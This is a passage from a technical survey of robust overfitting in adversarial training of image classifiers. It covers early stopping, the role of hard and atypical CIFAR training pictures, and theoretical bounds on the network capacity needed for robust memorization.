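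On SVHN and CIFAR-10 the effect is much smaller under the ℓ2 budget. One likely reason is that this budget is tighter. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Wei and colleagues' results with per-pixel budgets partly fit this explanation. The decline in robust accuracy was slight at 2/255 and grew to 5.3 points as the budget rose to 8/255, but it then shrank to 4.6 points at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. But peak robust accuracy was also lower at the larger budgets (47.8% at 8/255, 38.7% at 12/255 and 31.3% at 16/255), so at each of these three budgets the network lost between 10% and 12% of its peak.

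The decline also occurs with methods other than PGD-AT. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES on CIFAR-10 until it converged, its robust test error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. (The best network's error was 45.0% against their own attack, which was slightly stronger than the one in the TRADES code.) When training used a single-step attack, the error rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

Single-step training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the single-step attack it trains against, but its accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to nearly zero. Running PGD on a batch of training pictures reveals this failure immediately, but it doesn't reveal robust overfitting, because in that case the network does withstand the attack on the training set.

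Rice and colleagues concluded that the decline is a general property of how adversarial training poses the problem. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) offers a reason to doubt this. It reports that robust overfitting disappears when the attacker has a different objective from the trainer's and maximizes the margin by which a wrong class wins.

### The learning rate and the size of the network

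Robust overfitting occurred under all four of the smoother learning rate schedules that Rice and colleagues tried on a ResNet-18: many small drops over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine curve, and a cycle in which the rate rises and then returns to zero. They tried these because the peak had come just after the first drop in the learning rate, which suggested that the abrupt drop might have caused the overfitting. The lowest error under each smoother schedule was higher than the lowest under the abrupt one. Under the cyclic schedule, the best epoch came near the end, but lengthening the cycle to 300 epochs made both the best and the final network worse.

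Adjusting the abrupt learning rate schedule helped only a little. Dropping the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, but robustness then declined as before. On SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01, robust test error began to rise before any drop in the rate. A low learning rate seems to matter more than a sudden change in it, perhaps because small updates let the weights fit individual training images closely, though Rice and colleagues did not test that mechanism.

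Network size was another suspected cause. In ordinary training, test error often falls, then rises, then falls again as networks get larger, a curve known as double descent. Researchers often cite this to explain why very large networks don't overfit. Longer training also lets a network fit more complicated patterns, so one might expect longer training to be harmless too.

Rice and colleagues varied the width of their network and found double descent in robust test error, but at every width the final checkpoint was clearly worse than the best one. Doubling the width from 10 to 20 lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, so the gap narrowed only from 8.2 points to 7.0. Extra size and extra training time therefore have opposite effects on robustness, even though both help a network fit its training set.

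### Early stopping

The simplest response is early stopping, which keeps the network from before the decline. The trainer sets some pictures aside, measures robust accuracy on them during training, and keeps the saved network that scores highest. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. The ResNet-18 they selected this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% if they had used the test set to choose. A thousand pictures were enough because the sampling error is only about 1.6 points, and the curve on the held-out pictures closely followed the test curve.

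Keeping the network from the best epoch was enough for PGD-AT to match TRADES, the most prominent of several newer methods that had reported better robust accuracy than PGD-AT by 2020. The best published TRADES network had a robust error of 43.4% against a 20-step PGD attack. Rice and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD-AT, kept the best epoch, and measured a robust error of 42.3% against the same attack.

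The public code for TRADES stops training after epoch 76, although the paper describes a schedule of 100 epochs with the first drop in the learning rate at epoch 75. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the network saved just after that first drop was the most robust. Comparing such a network with a PGD-AT network from the end of training attributes to the new loss function a gain that comes from the choice of epoch. Rice and colleagues say the same of "virtually all" the recent improvements. Their argument means that the published comparisons had not measured what the newer methods added, though it doesn't make those methods useless.

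Both results in the TRADES comparison come from epochs chosen by test performance. This inflates a result slightly, though the ResNet-18 experiment suggests by only a fraction of a point. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and data augmentation, but none of these did significantly better than early stopping alone, even when combined with it. Only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping did significantly better.

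Early stopping avoids the decline but doesn't explain it. At every network width, the most robust network had a higher robust training error than the final one, so stopping early leaves some training pictures unfitted. These tend to be difficult ones, such as the pictures that all of Lee and Chung's networks misclassified.

### Does newer work still find it?

When a model is trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images, its robust accuracy falls late in adversarial training. Wei and colleagues' ResNet-18 peaked at 47.8% robust accuracy at epoch 108 of 200 and finished at 42.5%. Lee and Chung (2026) still describe this decline, known as robust overfitting, as a central failure mode of adversarial training.

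Some recent papers report much smaller declines, but the training schedule can explain this. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), MART, an established variant of adversarial training, fell only from 54.83% at its best epoch to 54.38% at its last. Training lasted 110 epochs and the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100, so the schedule effectively included early stopping.

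The evidence is mixed for transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. Wei and colleagues found the same change in features between the best and last epochs of a small transformer on CIFAR-10. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained transformers that had already learned to classify ImageNet without attacks. Extending the adversarial training from 40 epochs to 80 brought no benefit and may have reduced robustness. A transformer that started from random weights reached only about 30% robust accuracy on its own training pictures, so it fit them too poorly for robust overfitting to begin.

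Longer training can also help. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), increasing training from 50 to 300 epochs with heavy data augmentation improved robust accuracy for every type of network tested, including ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. With heavy augmentation, the network rarely sees the same version of a picture twice.

There is also a theoretical case in which a network fits its attacked training data and stays robust on new data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on artificial pictures. One patch of each picture carries a signal that identifies the class, and the other patches are pure noise. If the training set is large enough for the strength of the signal and the attack is not too strong, training drives the robust training loss close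 to zero. After some rearrangement, their bound on test error under attack is:

$$\text{robust test error} \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here ‖μ‖ is the strength of the signal, τ the attacker's budget for each patch, σ the scale of the noise and C a constant. The attacker can cancel up to τ of the signal. If the remainder is large relative to the noise, the error is tiny. As τ approaches ‖μ‖, the bound approaches 1 and guarantees nothing. Real pictures don't keep signal and noise in separate patches, so the theorem is only weak evidence about CIFAR-10, but it does show that fitting attacked training data doesn't always damage robustness.

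Large synthetic datasets reduce the late drop in robust accuracy the most. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs. On the original images alone, accuracy against AutoAttack peaked at 54.57% around epoch 86 and ended at 44.89%. When they added 500,000 or more generated images, the difference in accuracy between the best and last epochs almost vanished, and the best epoch moved to the end of training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still includes generated images in its recommended recipe for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

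Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues took this furthest in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Their best network trained on 300 million different synthetic pictures and reached 74% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. In the runs behind their scaling laws, the network saw almost every picture only once, and memorizing a picture doesn't help later in training if that picture never appears again.

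## Which training examples are memorized?

The training images that a network fits only late in adversarial training are the obvious candidates for memorization. Three teams have looked for memorized images by ranking the training set and checking how networks handle the top-ranked images. They provide good evidence that networks memorize hard and unusual images, but much weaker evidence that networks memorize only those.

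### Ranking the pictures

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, rank pictures by their loss. They record the loss on the attacked version of each picture in every epoch and take the average. The difficulty of a picture x in a training set D is then:

$$d(x) = P\big(\bar{L}(x) < \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(\bar{L}(x) = \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

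Here L̄ is the average loss and x̃ is a picture drawn at random from D. So d is the share of pictures with a higher average loss than x, with ties counting half. For example, a picture with d = 0.03 is harder than 97% of the set. In the journal version, which has the same title, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) reverse the scale, so the hardest pictures have d close to 1.

The ranking is only useful if it describes the pictures and not one particular network, so Liu and colleagues compared difficulty values from different training runs. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33 per picture on average (the paper says 0.375). Switching to a larger network or training for twice as long gave differences below 0.04, but switching from PGD to no attack gave a difference of 0.17. The pictures that are hard to fit under attack therefore only partly overlap with those that are hard to fit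 without one.

The difference between two runs of the same network under PGD is 0.019 in one table and 0.086 in another. The second table also lists 0.019 for two runs without an attack, so the comparison of architectures may describe ordinary training instead. If so, difficulty under attack is noisier than the paper suggests, though 0.086 is still far below 0.33.

Lee and colleagues (2025) count how often the network misclassifies each picture up to epoch 90, shortly before the learning rate drops. This probably gives a ranking similar to one based on loss, since Liu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.95 between the two measures of difficulty.

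Xu and colleagues instead identify atypical pictures using Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores, which come from networks trained without attacks. Because they did not select pictures for failing under attack, some of their results are harder to attribute to how the pictures were chosen.

The easiest pictures in a class look much alike, while the hardest are more varied. Liu and colleagues note that some of the hardest are ambiguous or have the wrong label. In Lee and colleagues' ranking, the hard pictures come mostly from five CIFAR-10 classes (birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs). A network trained with PGD-AT had a robust accuracy of 36% on those classes and 68% on the other five.

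### When the network fits them

Liu and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training set into ten groups by difficulty, trained a ResNet-18 on the whole set with PGD-AT, and tracked the average loss of four groups. Early in training, loss fell much faster in the easiest group than in the other three. Late in training, it fell fastest in the two hardest of the four groups, and robust test error rose over the same epochs.

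Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in accuracy. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images did not change.

The hardest images are fitted late partly because of how the group is defined. An image is in this group because its average loss over the whole run was high, so if the network ends up fitting nearly everything, the group's loss has to fall late. The definition does not guarantee that test robustness will get worse at the same time, but the drop in the learning rate could have caused both changes.

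Comparing perturbation budgets provides limited evidence. As Lee and colleagues raised the budget, accuracy on hard training images rose more sharply late in training, and test accuracy fell further. In ordinary training with the same drop in learning rate, test accuracy fell only marginally.

### Training on hard pictures alone

If a network can do no more than memorize the hard pictures, training it only on those should teach it very little about new ones. Liu and colleagues tested this with three sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures: the easiest, the hardest and a random selection. Each set had the same number of pictures from every class.

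With PGD-AT, the network trained on the easiest images showed no late decline in robust test accuracy, while the one trained on random images showed the usual decline. The network trained on the hardest images never rose much above 10%, the level of random guessing. Training for 600 epochs, lowering the learning rate and changing the optimizer didn't help, although the other optimizer did fit the training images better. Networks trained on the hardest images without an attack, or with a single-step attack, did generalize to new images to some extent.

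Lee and colleagues' comparison of the easiest and hardest 10,000 pictures covered smaller budgets too:

| Budget in training | Easiest 10,000: clean | Easiest 10,000: robust | Hardest 10,000: clean | Hardest 10,000: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

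Even at a perturbation budget of 2/255, well below the usual one, the network trained on hard images was 30 percentage points behind in clean accuracy and 39 behind in robust accuracy.

These subsets were not balanced by class, so the networks trained on hard pictures saw relatively few ships and trucks, which must have lowered their accuracy somewhat. The imbalance can't be the main reason for the failure, because training on Liu and colleagues' balanced subset of hard pictures failed as well.

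Networks trained on hard pictures also seem to change their answers more abruptly. Liu and colleagues estimated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. At 8/255, the bound was about 145,000 after training on the easiest pictures, 936,000 on random ones and 5.7 million on the hardest. The bound for the hardest set was 39 times that for the easiest, compared with 12 times at 2/255. Such bounds can be very loose, so only the comparison is of much use, but it is consistent with a network that stores separate answers for neighbouring regions and switches sharply between them.

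Hard pictures can still be useful when the training set also includes easier ones. Liu and colleagues also trained on the easiest 10,000 pictures, then the easiest 20,000, and so on up to all 50,000. Adding harder pictures improved robust test accuracy, but only with early stopping.

### Do atypical pictures help with their relatives?

According to Feldman's theory, memorizing a rare image is useful because it helps the model classify similar images later. Xu and colleagues tested whether memorization still helps in this way under adversarial attack.

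Xu and colleagues used Feldman and Zhang's influence values as well as their memorization scores. The influence of a training picture on a test picture is how much the probability of labelling the test picture correctly falls when the training picture is left out. Xu and colleagues counted a test picture as atypical if an atypical training picture had an influence above 0.15 on it. Each atypical test picture therefore has at least one known training picture, usually similar in appearance, that helps the model label it correctly in ordinary training.

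They then ran PGD-AT on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. By the end, both networks classified almost all the unaltered atypical training images correctly. Under attack, the ResNet18 classified about 80% of them correctly and the larger network nearly 100%. On the atypical test images, clean accuracy rose gradually to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed at about 10% from the early epochs to the last, regardless of how well the networks fitted the training images.

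A later experiment in the same paper breaks the change down by type of image. The table compares the most robust epoch of one PGD-AT run, around epoch 80 of 160, with the epoch that had the best clean accuracy, near the end. The run trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

| Test pictures | Clean, most robust epoch | Clean, late epoch | Robust, most robust epoch | Robust, late epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
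| All | 56.9% | 57.8% | 27.4% | 21.9% |
| Typical | 90.6% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Atypical | 29.5% | 40.1% | 7.7% | 8.3% |

Between the two epochs, clean accuracy on atypical pictures rose by 10.6 points, but robust accuracy on them rose by only 0.6 points. Robust accuracy on typical pictures fell by 8 points. The late decline therefore occurred on common kinds of pictures that the network had been handling fairly well, while it already had almost no robustness on the rare kinds.

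Low robust accuracy on atypical pictures is unsurprising, because the selection favours test pictures that networks find difficult. The contrast with clean accuracy is more informative, because the selection used only the behaviour of ordinary networks on unaltered pictures, which did not guarantee that clean accuracy would rise while robust accuracy stayed flat. In Feldman's terms, there was coupling for clean accuracy but not for accuracy under attack.

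### The plate that looks like an apple

Xu and colleagues also found that atypical pictures do harm. They called a training picture typical if its memorization score was below 0.02, and trained networks on all the typical pictures plus 0%, 20% or 100% of the atypical ones. They then tested each network on typical test pictures.

With no atypical pictures in the training set, an adversarially trained ResNet18 finished with 92% clean accuracy and 52% robust accuracy. With all of them included, it finished with 85% and 44%. The larger training set consisted of real photographs with mostly correct labels, but the network trained on it was worse at recognizing common pictures. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In ordinary training, adding atypical pictures did no harm, and on CIFAR-100 it slightly raised accuracy on typical pictures.

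Their example is a CIFAR-100 picture labelled "plate" that looks very much like an apple. Without an attack, a network can link the label to some faint detail of that one photograph and still recognize apples as before. In adversarial training, a detail that the attacker can erase doesn't help, so the network has to rely on something more visible, such as the overall shape or colouring, which apples share. If it learns to link such features to "plate", it will misclassify some apples, or will do so after only a small adversarial perturbation. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that adversarially trained networks use more meaningful features, so memorizing an odd picture mixes up what they have learned about the classes.

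To find other such pictures, they looked for atypical training pictures whose attacked versions the network misclassified with high confidence. In every example they show, the network gave the wrong class a probability above 0.8, and the picture resembles that class.

Their attempt to confirm the mechanism is less convincing. They compared the network's internal representations of typical pictures from different classes and report that the average "cosine distance" fell from 0.66 with no atypical pictures to 0.59 with all of them. They take this to mean that the classes moved closer together. But the formula they print is for cosine similarity, which falls when representations move apart. They probably left out a subtraction from 1, but if they did calculate the numbers with the printed formula, the classes moved further apart.

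Xu and colleagues excluded from the typical test set any picture on which an atypical training picture had an influence above 0.02, and any picture that ordinary networks labelled correctly less than 80% of the time. This removed most of the pictures that atypical training data could have helped with, so the losses of 7 and 8 points reflect the harm from atypical pictures but little of the benefit. Atypical pictures also weren't the only source of the decline, since late in training, accuracy on typical pictures fell slightly even when the training set contained no atypical pictures.

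### Taking the hard pictures out

If hard pictures reduce robustness more than they improve it, removing them should help. Lee and colleagues removed 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and trained with PGD-AT. They measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack, a stronger test than PGD alone.

| Pictures removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
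| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hard images raised robust accuracy by about 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. Removing more than a fifth of the data made robust accuracy decline again. The benefit also depended on the perturbation budget. Removing the hardest tenth of the images raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at 8/255 and 0.7 at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.3 at 2/255.

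The result also varied between datasets and attacks. Removing the hardest tenth of the training examples raised robust accuracy by 5.7 points on SVHN and 0.7 on CIFAR-100, but made no real difference on STL-10, a small dataset of larger images. On CIFAR-10, the 0.8-point gain became a 0.3-point loss when the attack was plain PGD.

The timing of the removal probably explains most of the apparent conflict between this result and Liu and colleagues' finding that harder pictures improve the best epoch. In the runs where Lee and colleagues varied the number of pictures removed, they first trained the network on the full set for 90 epochs, then removed the hard pictures just before the learning rate dropped. By then the network had presumably learned most of what it could from them. Liu and colleagues never included the hard pictures when they trained networks on easier subsets.

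A smaller experiment supports this reading. Lee and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 hard and 10,000 random images until the learning rate dropped. Robust test accuracy then rose when they continued with only the random images, but fell when they kept the hard ones in. Halving a training set would normally make overfitting worse, so the rise is hard to explain unless the hard images were reducing robust accuracy at that stage.

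Difficulty itself may not be the reason removal helps. Lee and colleagues removed the hardest pictures regardless of class, which meant removing far more cats than trucks. They also tried removing the hardest tenth of each class. With TRADES, robust accuracy was 54.08% after training on the full set, 54.64% after the unbalanced removal and 54.22% after the balanced one. Three other measures of difficulty gave a similar pattern, except that balanced removal left robust accuracy slightly below that of the full set.

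Lee and colleagues conclude that balancing makes the selection of harmful pictures less effective, because classes differ in how many they contain. That may be right, but part of the benefit of unbalanced removal could come from changing the class proportions. With fewer cats in the training set, for instance, a network might mistake fewer dogs for cats. Removing as many pictures from each class as the unbalanced selection did, but choosing them at random, would separate the two explanations. The differences are also tiny, and with 10,000 test pictures, the sampling error on an accuracy near 54% is about half a point.

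### Giving the hard pictures random labels

In Lee and colleagues' random-label experiment, some networks trained with random labels on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 pictures and others without those pictures at all. These are the results after 200 epochs:

| The 5,000 hardest pictures | PGD-AT, clean | PGD-AT, robust | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 86.82% | 46.07% | 84.83% | 46.69% |
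| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% | 82.11% | 46.15% |
| Left out | 85.99% | 48.81% | 84.71% | 48.78% |

Training on very hard pictures with correct labels gave only about half a point more robust accuracy than training on them with random labels. Leaving those pictures out gave two to three points more than either. By this measure, fitting the correct label of a very hard picture harms a network about as much as fitting a random one.

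Leaving the pictures out of training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points with PGD-AT and 0.1 with TRADES. Giving them random labels instead lowered it by 4.5 points with PGD-AT, so most of that drop comes from training on wrong labels, not from losing the correct ones.

Random labels on the 5,000 easiest pictures did lower robust accuracy, but some of the contrast with the hardest pictures would appear under any ranking that puts unusual pictures at one end. An easy picture resembles many others, so a wrong label on it conflicts with much more of the training data than a wrong label on an unusual picture does. A third group of 5,000 randomly chosen pictures would have helped show how unusual the hardest ones are.

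Still, this result is some of the best evidence in the study, because the outcome is accuracy on other pictures. Choosing pictures that networks find hard doesn't by itself determine how their labels will affect test accuracy. The result also agrees with that of Lee and Chung, who chose their pictures differently.

### How much does the selection explain?

Lee and colleagues found that a network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest pictures when it trained on them, and 0% when it did not. When they left out the 5,000 easiest pictures instead, the network still got many of them right. They conclude that only hard examples show "the memorization property".

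The 0% result was close to inevitable. The hardest 5,000 pictures were selected because a network kept misclassifying them for 90 epochs, even while training on them, so a network that has never seen them is unlikely to do better. Networks trained this way also fail under attack on about half of all new pictures, so one would expect them to fail on the hardest tenth of the training set when it is held out. The 100% result shows that the network can fit these pictures under attack, but the random-label experiments had already shown that networks can fit almost anything.

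The size of the robust generalization gap also counts against the claim that only hard examples are memorized, because the gap equals the average robust memorization score. Dong and colleagues' TRADES network with augmentation and weight decay had a robust accuracy of 97.28% on its training set and 49.16% on the test set, so its average score is about 0.48. Even if the hardest tenth of the pictures all had the maximum score of 1, they would contribute only 0.10 to that average, and the other nine tenths would have to average about 0.42. Much of the memorization in such a network must therefore involve pictures of medium difficulty, which these studies hardly examine.

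Someone could also use this gap to guess whether a particular picture was in the training set, which is called membership inference. A simple rule would be to attack the picture and guess that it was in the training set if the network still classifies it correctly. Dong and colleagues' network does so for 97% of training pictures and 51% of new ones, so the rule would be correct about 73% of the time with equal numbers of each. But that success rate follows directly from the generalization gap, so it would not be independent evidence of memorization. A method that could distinguish training pictures from new ones even when the network resists attacks on both equally well would be better evidence.

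Some changes would make the held-out test more informative. The simplest is to leave out 5,000 random pictures and report the results by difficulty. This would show how the dependence on having seen a picture changes from the hardest pictures to the easiest, instead of only at the two ends. Researchers could also choose the pictures by something other than failure under attack, such as people's judgments of how typical they look. Xu and colleagues took a step in that direction by using scores from ordinary training. Researchers could also use one set of networks to choose the pictures and another to measure them. That would stop chance failures from inflating the gap, though pictures that are hard for every network would still score low when left out.

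The most thorough approach would be to repeat Feldman and Zhang's experiment with adversarial training, measuring robust accuracy on each picture instead of clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that comparing networks trained with and without each picture would identify hard examples directly, but they found it impractical. One full run of their network took 47 hours on a single graphics processor, so 4,000 runs on 70% of the data would take about 15 years. Smaller networks would train faster, and a few dozen runs would probably be enough to measure groups of pictures, though not individual ones.

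## Why would training memorize instead of learning robust features?

Adversarial training trains a network to give the right label throughout the region around each training picture. The network can do that by learning features that survive an attack on any picture, or by storing an answer for each region. Li and Li have the most developed theory of why networks store so many answers. It covers how large a network each solution needs and which solution gradient descent reaches.

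### A classifier that stores its training set

Li and Li start from the lookup-table classifier described earlier. For two classes, with labels −1 and +1, they write it as:

$$f_S(x) = f_{\text{clean}}(x)\Big(1-\mathbb{1}\big\{x \in \textstyle\bigcup_{i} B(x_i,\epsilon)\big\}\Big) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\mathbb{1}\{x \in B(x_i,\epsilon)\}$$

f_clean is an ordinary network, B(xᵢ, ε) is the ball of radius ε around training picture xᵢ, and 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The first term gives f_clean's output outside the balls, and the second gives the stored label inside them.

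Robust training error is zero because an attacker who starts from a training picture can't leave that picture's ball. New pictures normally fall outside every ball, where the classifier is as accurate and as easy to fool as the ordinary network.

Balls with different labels must not overlap, so Li and Li assume that the two classes are more than 2ε apart. Real pictures, such as those in CIFAR-10, meet this condition. At the usual budget of ε = 8/255, 2ε is about 0.06 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the largest difference in any pixel value between pictures of different classes. The closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes differ by 0.212, and no test picture comes within 0.220 of a training picture from another class.

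On CIFAR-10, then, no ball with a wrong label reaches the region around a test picture, so all the errors on attacked test pictures come from f_clean. Li and Li derive that a network can add robust memorization to a fragile classifier without losing clean accuracy, but they assume that f_clean is fragile.

Separation also means that a robust alternative exists. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible picture. If classes are at least 2r apart, a perturbation smaller than r leaves a cat picture less than r from the nearest possible cat picture and more than r from every other class, so the answer can't change. But building this classifier requires knowing every picture that could belong to each class, and the theorem doesn't show how to learn that from 50,000 examples. The data therefore don't force a network to memorize,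 but the questions of what the robust alternative requires and whether training can find it remain.

Li and Li also looked for signs of the stored balls in trained networks. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they measured how steeply the loss could rise at different distances from the training pictures. The loss was flat within the training budget and very steep beyond it. A network with purely robust features could produce that pattern too, since training does not require flatness beyond the budget. The comparison with test pictures is more useful. As training on CIFAR-10 went on, the loss within the budget became flatter around training pictures and steeper around test pictures, as one would expect if the network treated the training pictures as special cases.

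They support this with a bound that relates the robust generalization gap to the steepness of the loss around new pictures. The bound multiplies the steepness by N^(−1/(D+2)), where N is the number of training pictures and D is the number of values in each. For CIFAR-10 this factor is about 0.996, and doubling the training set would hardly change it. The bound therefore can't explain why extra data help as much as they do.

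### How large a network each solution needs

Li and Li assume that an accurate but fragile classifier exists with a number of parameters polynomial in D. They prove that adding the stored balls takes roughly N × D more parameters. To check whether an input lies in a ball, a network can add up the squared differences between the input and the stored picture over all D values and compare the total with ε². A small block of ReLU units (which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise) can approximate each square, and two more units can turn the comparison into a soft switch. Each ball therefore needs about D parameters, times a logarithmic factor that depends on the required precision.

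For CIFAR-10, N × D is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters. This leaves out constants and logarithms, and a single factor of ln 3,072 (about 8) would raise it to 1.2 billion. But the WRN-28-10 that fitted adversarial examples with random labels has only about 36.5 million parameters. So 154 million is roughly what one particular construction needs, and trained networks can fit the data with far fewer, at least when robustness is measured with a PGD attack.

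Li and Li prove that for some data distributions, any ReLU network with fewer than exponentially many parameters in D has a robust test error above a fixed constant. They conclude that memorizing takes far fewer parameters than learning a robust classifier, which "may lead" adversarial training to memorize.

The proof depends heavily on the kind of data it uses. Exponentially many points lie very close to a flat piece of the clean classifier's decision boundary, each at least 2ε from the others. Some are on one side and some on the other, and each point's side determines its label. A clean classifier only has to check the side. But an attacker can push any point across the boundary, so a robust classifier has to learn the label for each location, and the proof allows those labels to follow any pattern.

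In this worst case, there is no robust feature to learn. The robust classifier is itself a lookup table, with an entry for every point in the distribution instead of every point in the training set. The theorem therefore compares a small table with an enormous one, and doesn't show that robust features require a lot of capacity where they exist. Natural images can't be an example of this worst case, since the best networks classify about three quarters of attacked CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

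Li and Li tested the role of size by training networks of different widths with PGD. On CIFAR-10, robust training accuracy was 64.19% for the narrowest network, 79.82% at twice the width, 97.37% at five times and 99.57% at ten times. On MNIST, the three smallest networks gave the same answer for every picture, although ordinary training at that size produced an accurate classifier. Fitting attacked pictures therefore takes more capacity than fitting clean ones. But the robust generalization gap began to shrink in the largest networks, so extra capacity doesn't go only into memorization.

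### Memorization at realistic attack budgets

How hard a region is to store should depend on its size. Kim and colleagues express that size as the ratio ρ, the attack radius divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled pictures. At ρ = 1, regions with different labels touch. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) reports that half the smallest distance is 27/255 for the CIFAR-10 training and test sets together. With the usual attack radius of 8/255, ρ is about 0.30.

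The table shows how many parameters Kim and colleagues prove are enough to memorize any N pictures under ℓ2 perturbations. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and an extra D parameters for connections to the input.

| Ratio ρ | Enough parameters | With CIFAR-10's N and D |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√D) | √N | About 220, for ρ up to 0.00000007 |
| From there to 1/(5√D) | N · D^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2) | Up to about 22,000, for ρ up to 0.0036 |
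| Above 1/(5√D) | N · D² · ρ⁴ | About 3.6 billion at ρ = 0.30 |

For radii in the middle range, the network may misclassify an arbitrarily small part of each region. For the smallest radii, robust memorization needs about √N parameters, the same as ordinary memorization. The usual CIFAR-10 perturbation radius is far outside that smallest range.

These figures are very rough. At ρ = 0.0036, where the last two rows meet, one formula gives 22,000 and the other 80, so the missing constants and logarithms matter a great deal. The ratio of 0.30 comes from per-pixel distances, but the formulas use ℓ2 distances, so it is only a stand-in. Kim and colleagues count every entry in the weight matrices, including zeros, which probably explains why their figure exceeds Li and Li's 154 million.

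They also prove that for some datasets, the first layer must have a width of at least ρ² times D or N − 1, whichever is smaller. Their example gives one label to the origin and the other to the D points one unit along each axis. A first layer with fewer than D units ignores some directions. If it is too narrow, one of those directions connects an input in the region around the origin to an input in the region around another point, and no later layer can tell those two inputs apart. At ρ = 0.30, this means a width of about 270, or 830,000 parameters in the first layer.

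For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, the bounds therefore place the required number of parameters between about a million and several billion. The networks in these experiments have tens of millions, so the bounds don't determine whether they have enough capacity.

Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) find in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* that, whatever its depth, a network narrower than the input dimension D needs a width proportional to log N to robustly memorize N examples at a radius that does not shrink as N grows. They also find that this width is sufficient, but only for radii that shrink as D grows. For images with 3,072 values and ℓ2 attacks, the sufficiency result requires ρ below about 0.0027, roughly a hundredth of the realistic ratio. A sharper version from their proof allows ρ up to about 0.15, but only at widths close to 3,072.

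Egosi and colleagues' construction covers every radius for which memorization is possible with a width of D + 6, or 3,078. Its depth grows at least in proportion to N × D, which would mean about 154 million layers. Their lower bound on width is also weak at this scale, since at ρ = 0.30 it rules out only networks one or two units wide. These results show that robust memorization is possible, but not that it is easy, and a network's size doesn't determine which solution gradient descent finds.

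### Three phases of training

For the second part of their theory, Li and Li analyze gradient descent on artificial images made of patches. One patch contains the signal, which is a fixed direction multiplied by the label and a strength α. The other patches contain random noise that is orthogonal to the signal and drawn anew for each image. During training, the attacker can change only the signal patch, and only along the signal direction.

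The network has two layers, and it raises each filter's response to a power, which is 3 in the detailed proof. Let U be the network's response to the signal direction and V its response to the noise in a particular picture. The margin, which is positive when the network is right, is then:

$$\text{clean: } \alpha^3 U + V \qquad\qquad \text{attacked: } (\alpha-\epsilon)^3 U + V$$

The loss gives a weight of 1 − λ to the clean picture and λ to the attacked one. Leaving out common factors, gradient descent strengthens the response to the signal in proportion to:

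$$(1-\lambda)\,\alpha^3\,\psi(\text{clean margin}) + \lambda\,(\alpha-\epsilon)^3\,\psi(\text{attacked margin}), \qquad \psi(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

The function ψ is 0.5 at a margin of zero and falls towards zero as the margin grows, so a picture that the network already classifies confidently hardly affects training.

Suppose α = 10, ε = 9 and λ = 0.9. At first, both margins are near zero and the expression is about 50, almost all of it from the clean picture. The network learns the signal increasingly fast.

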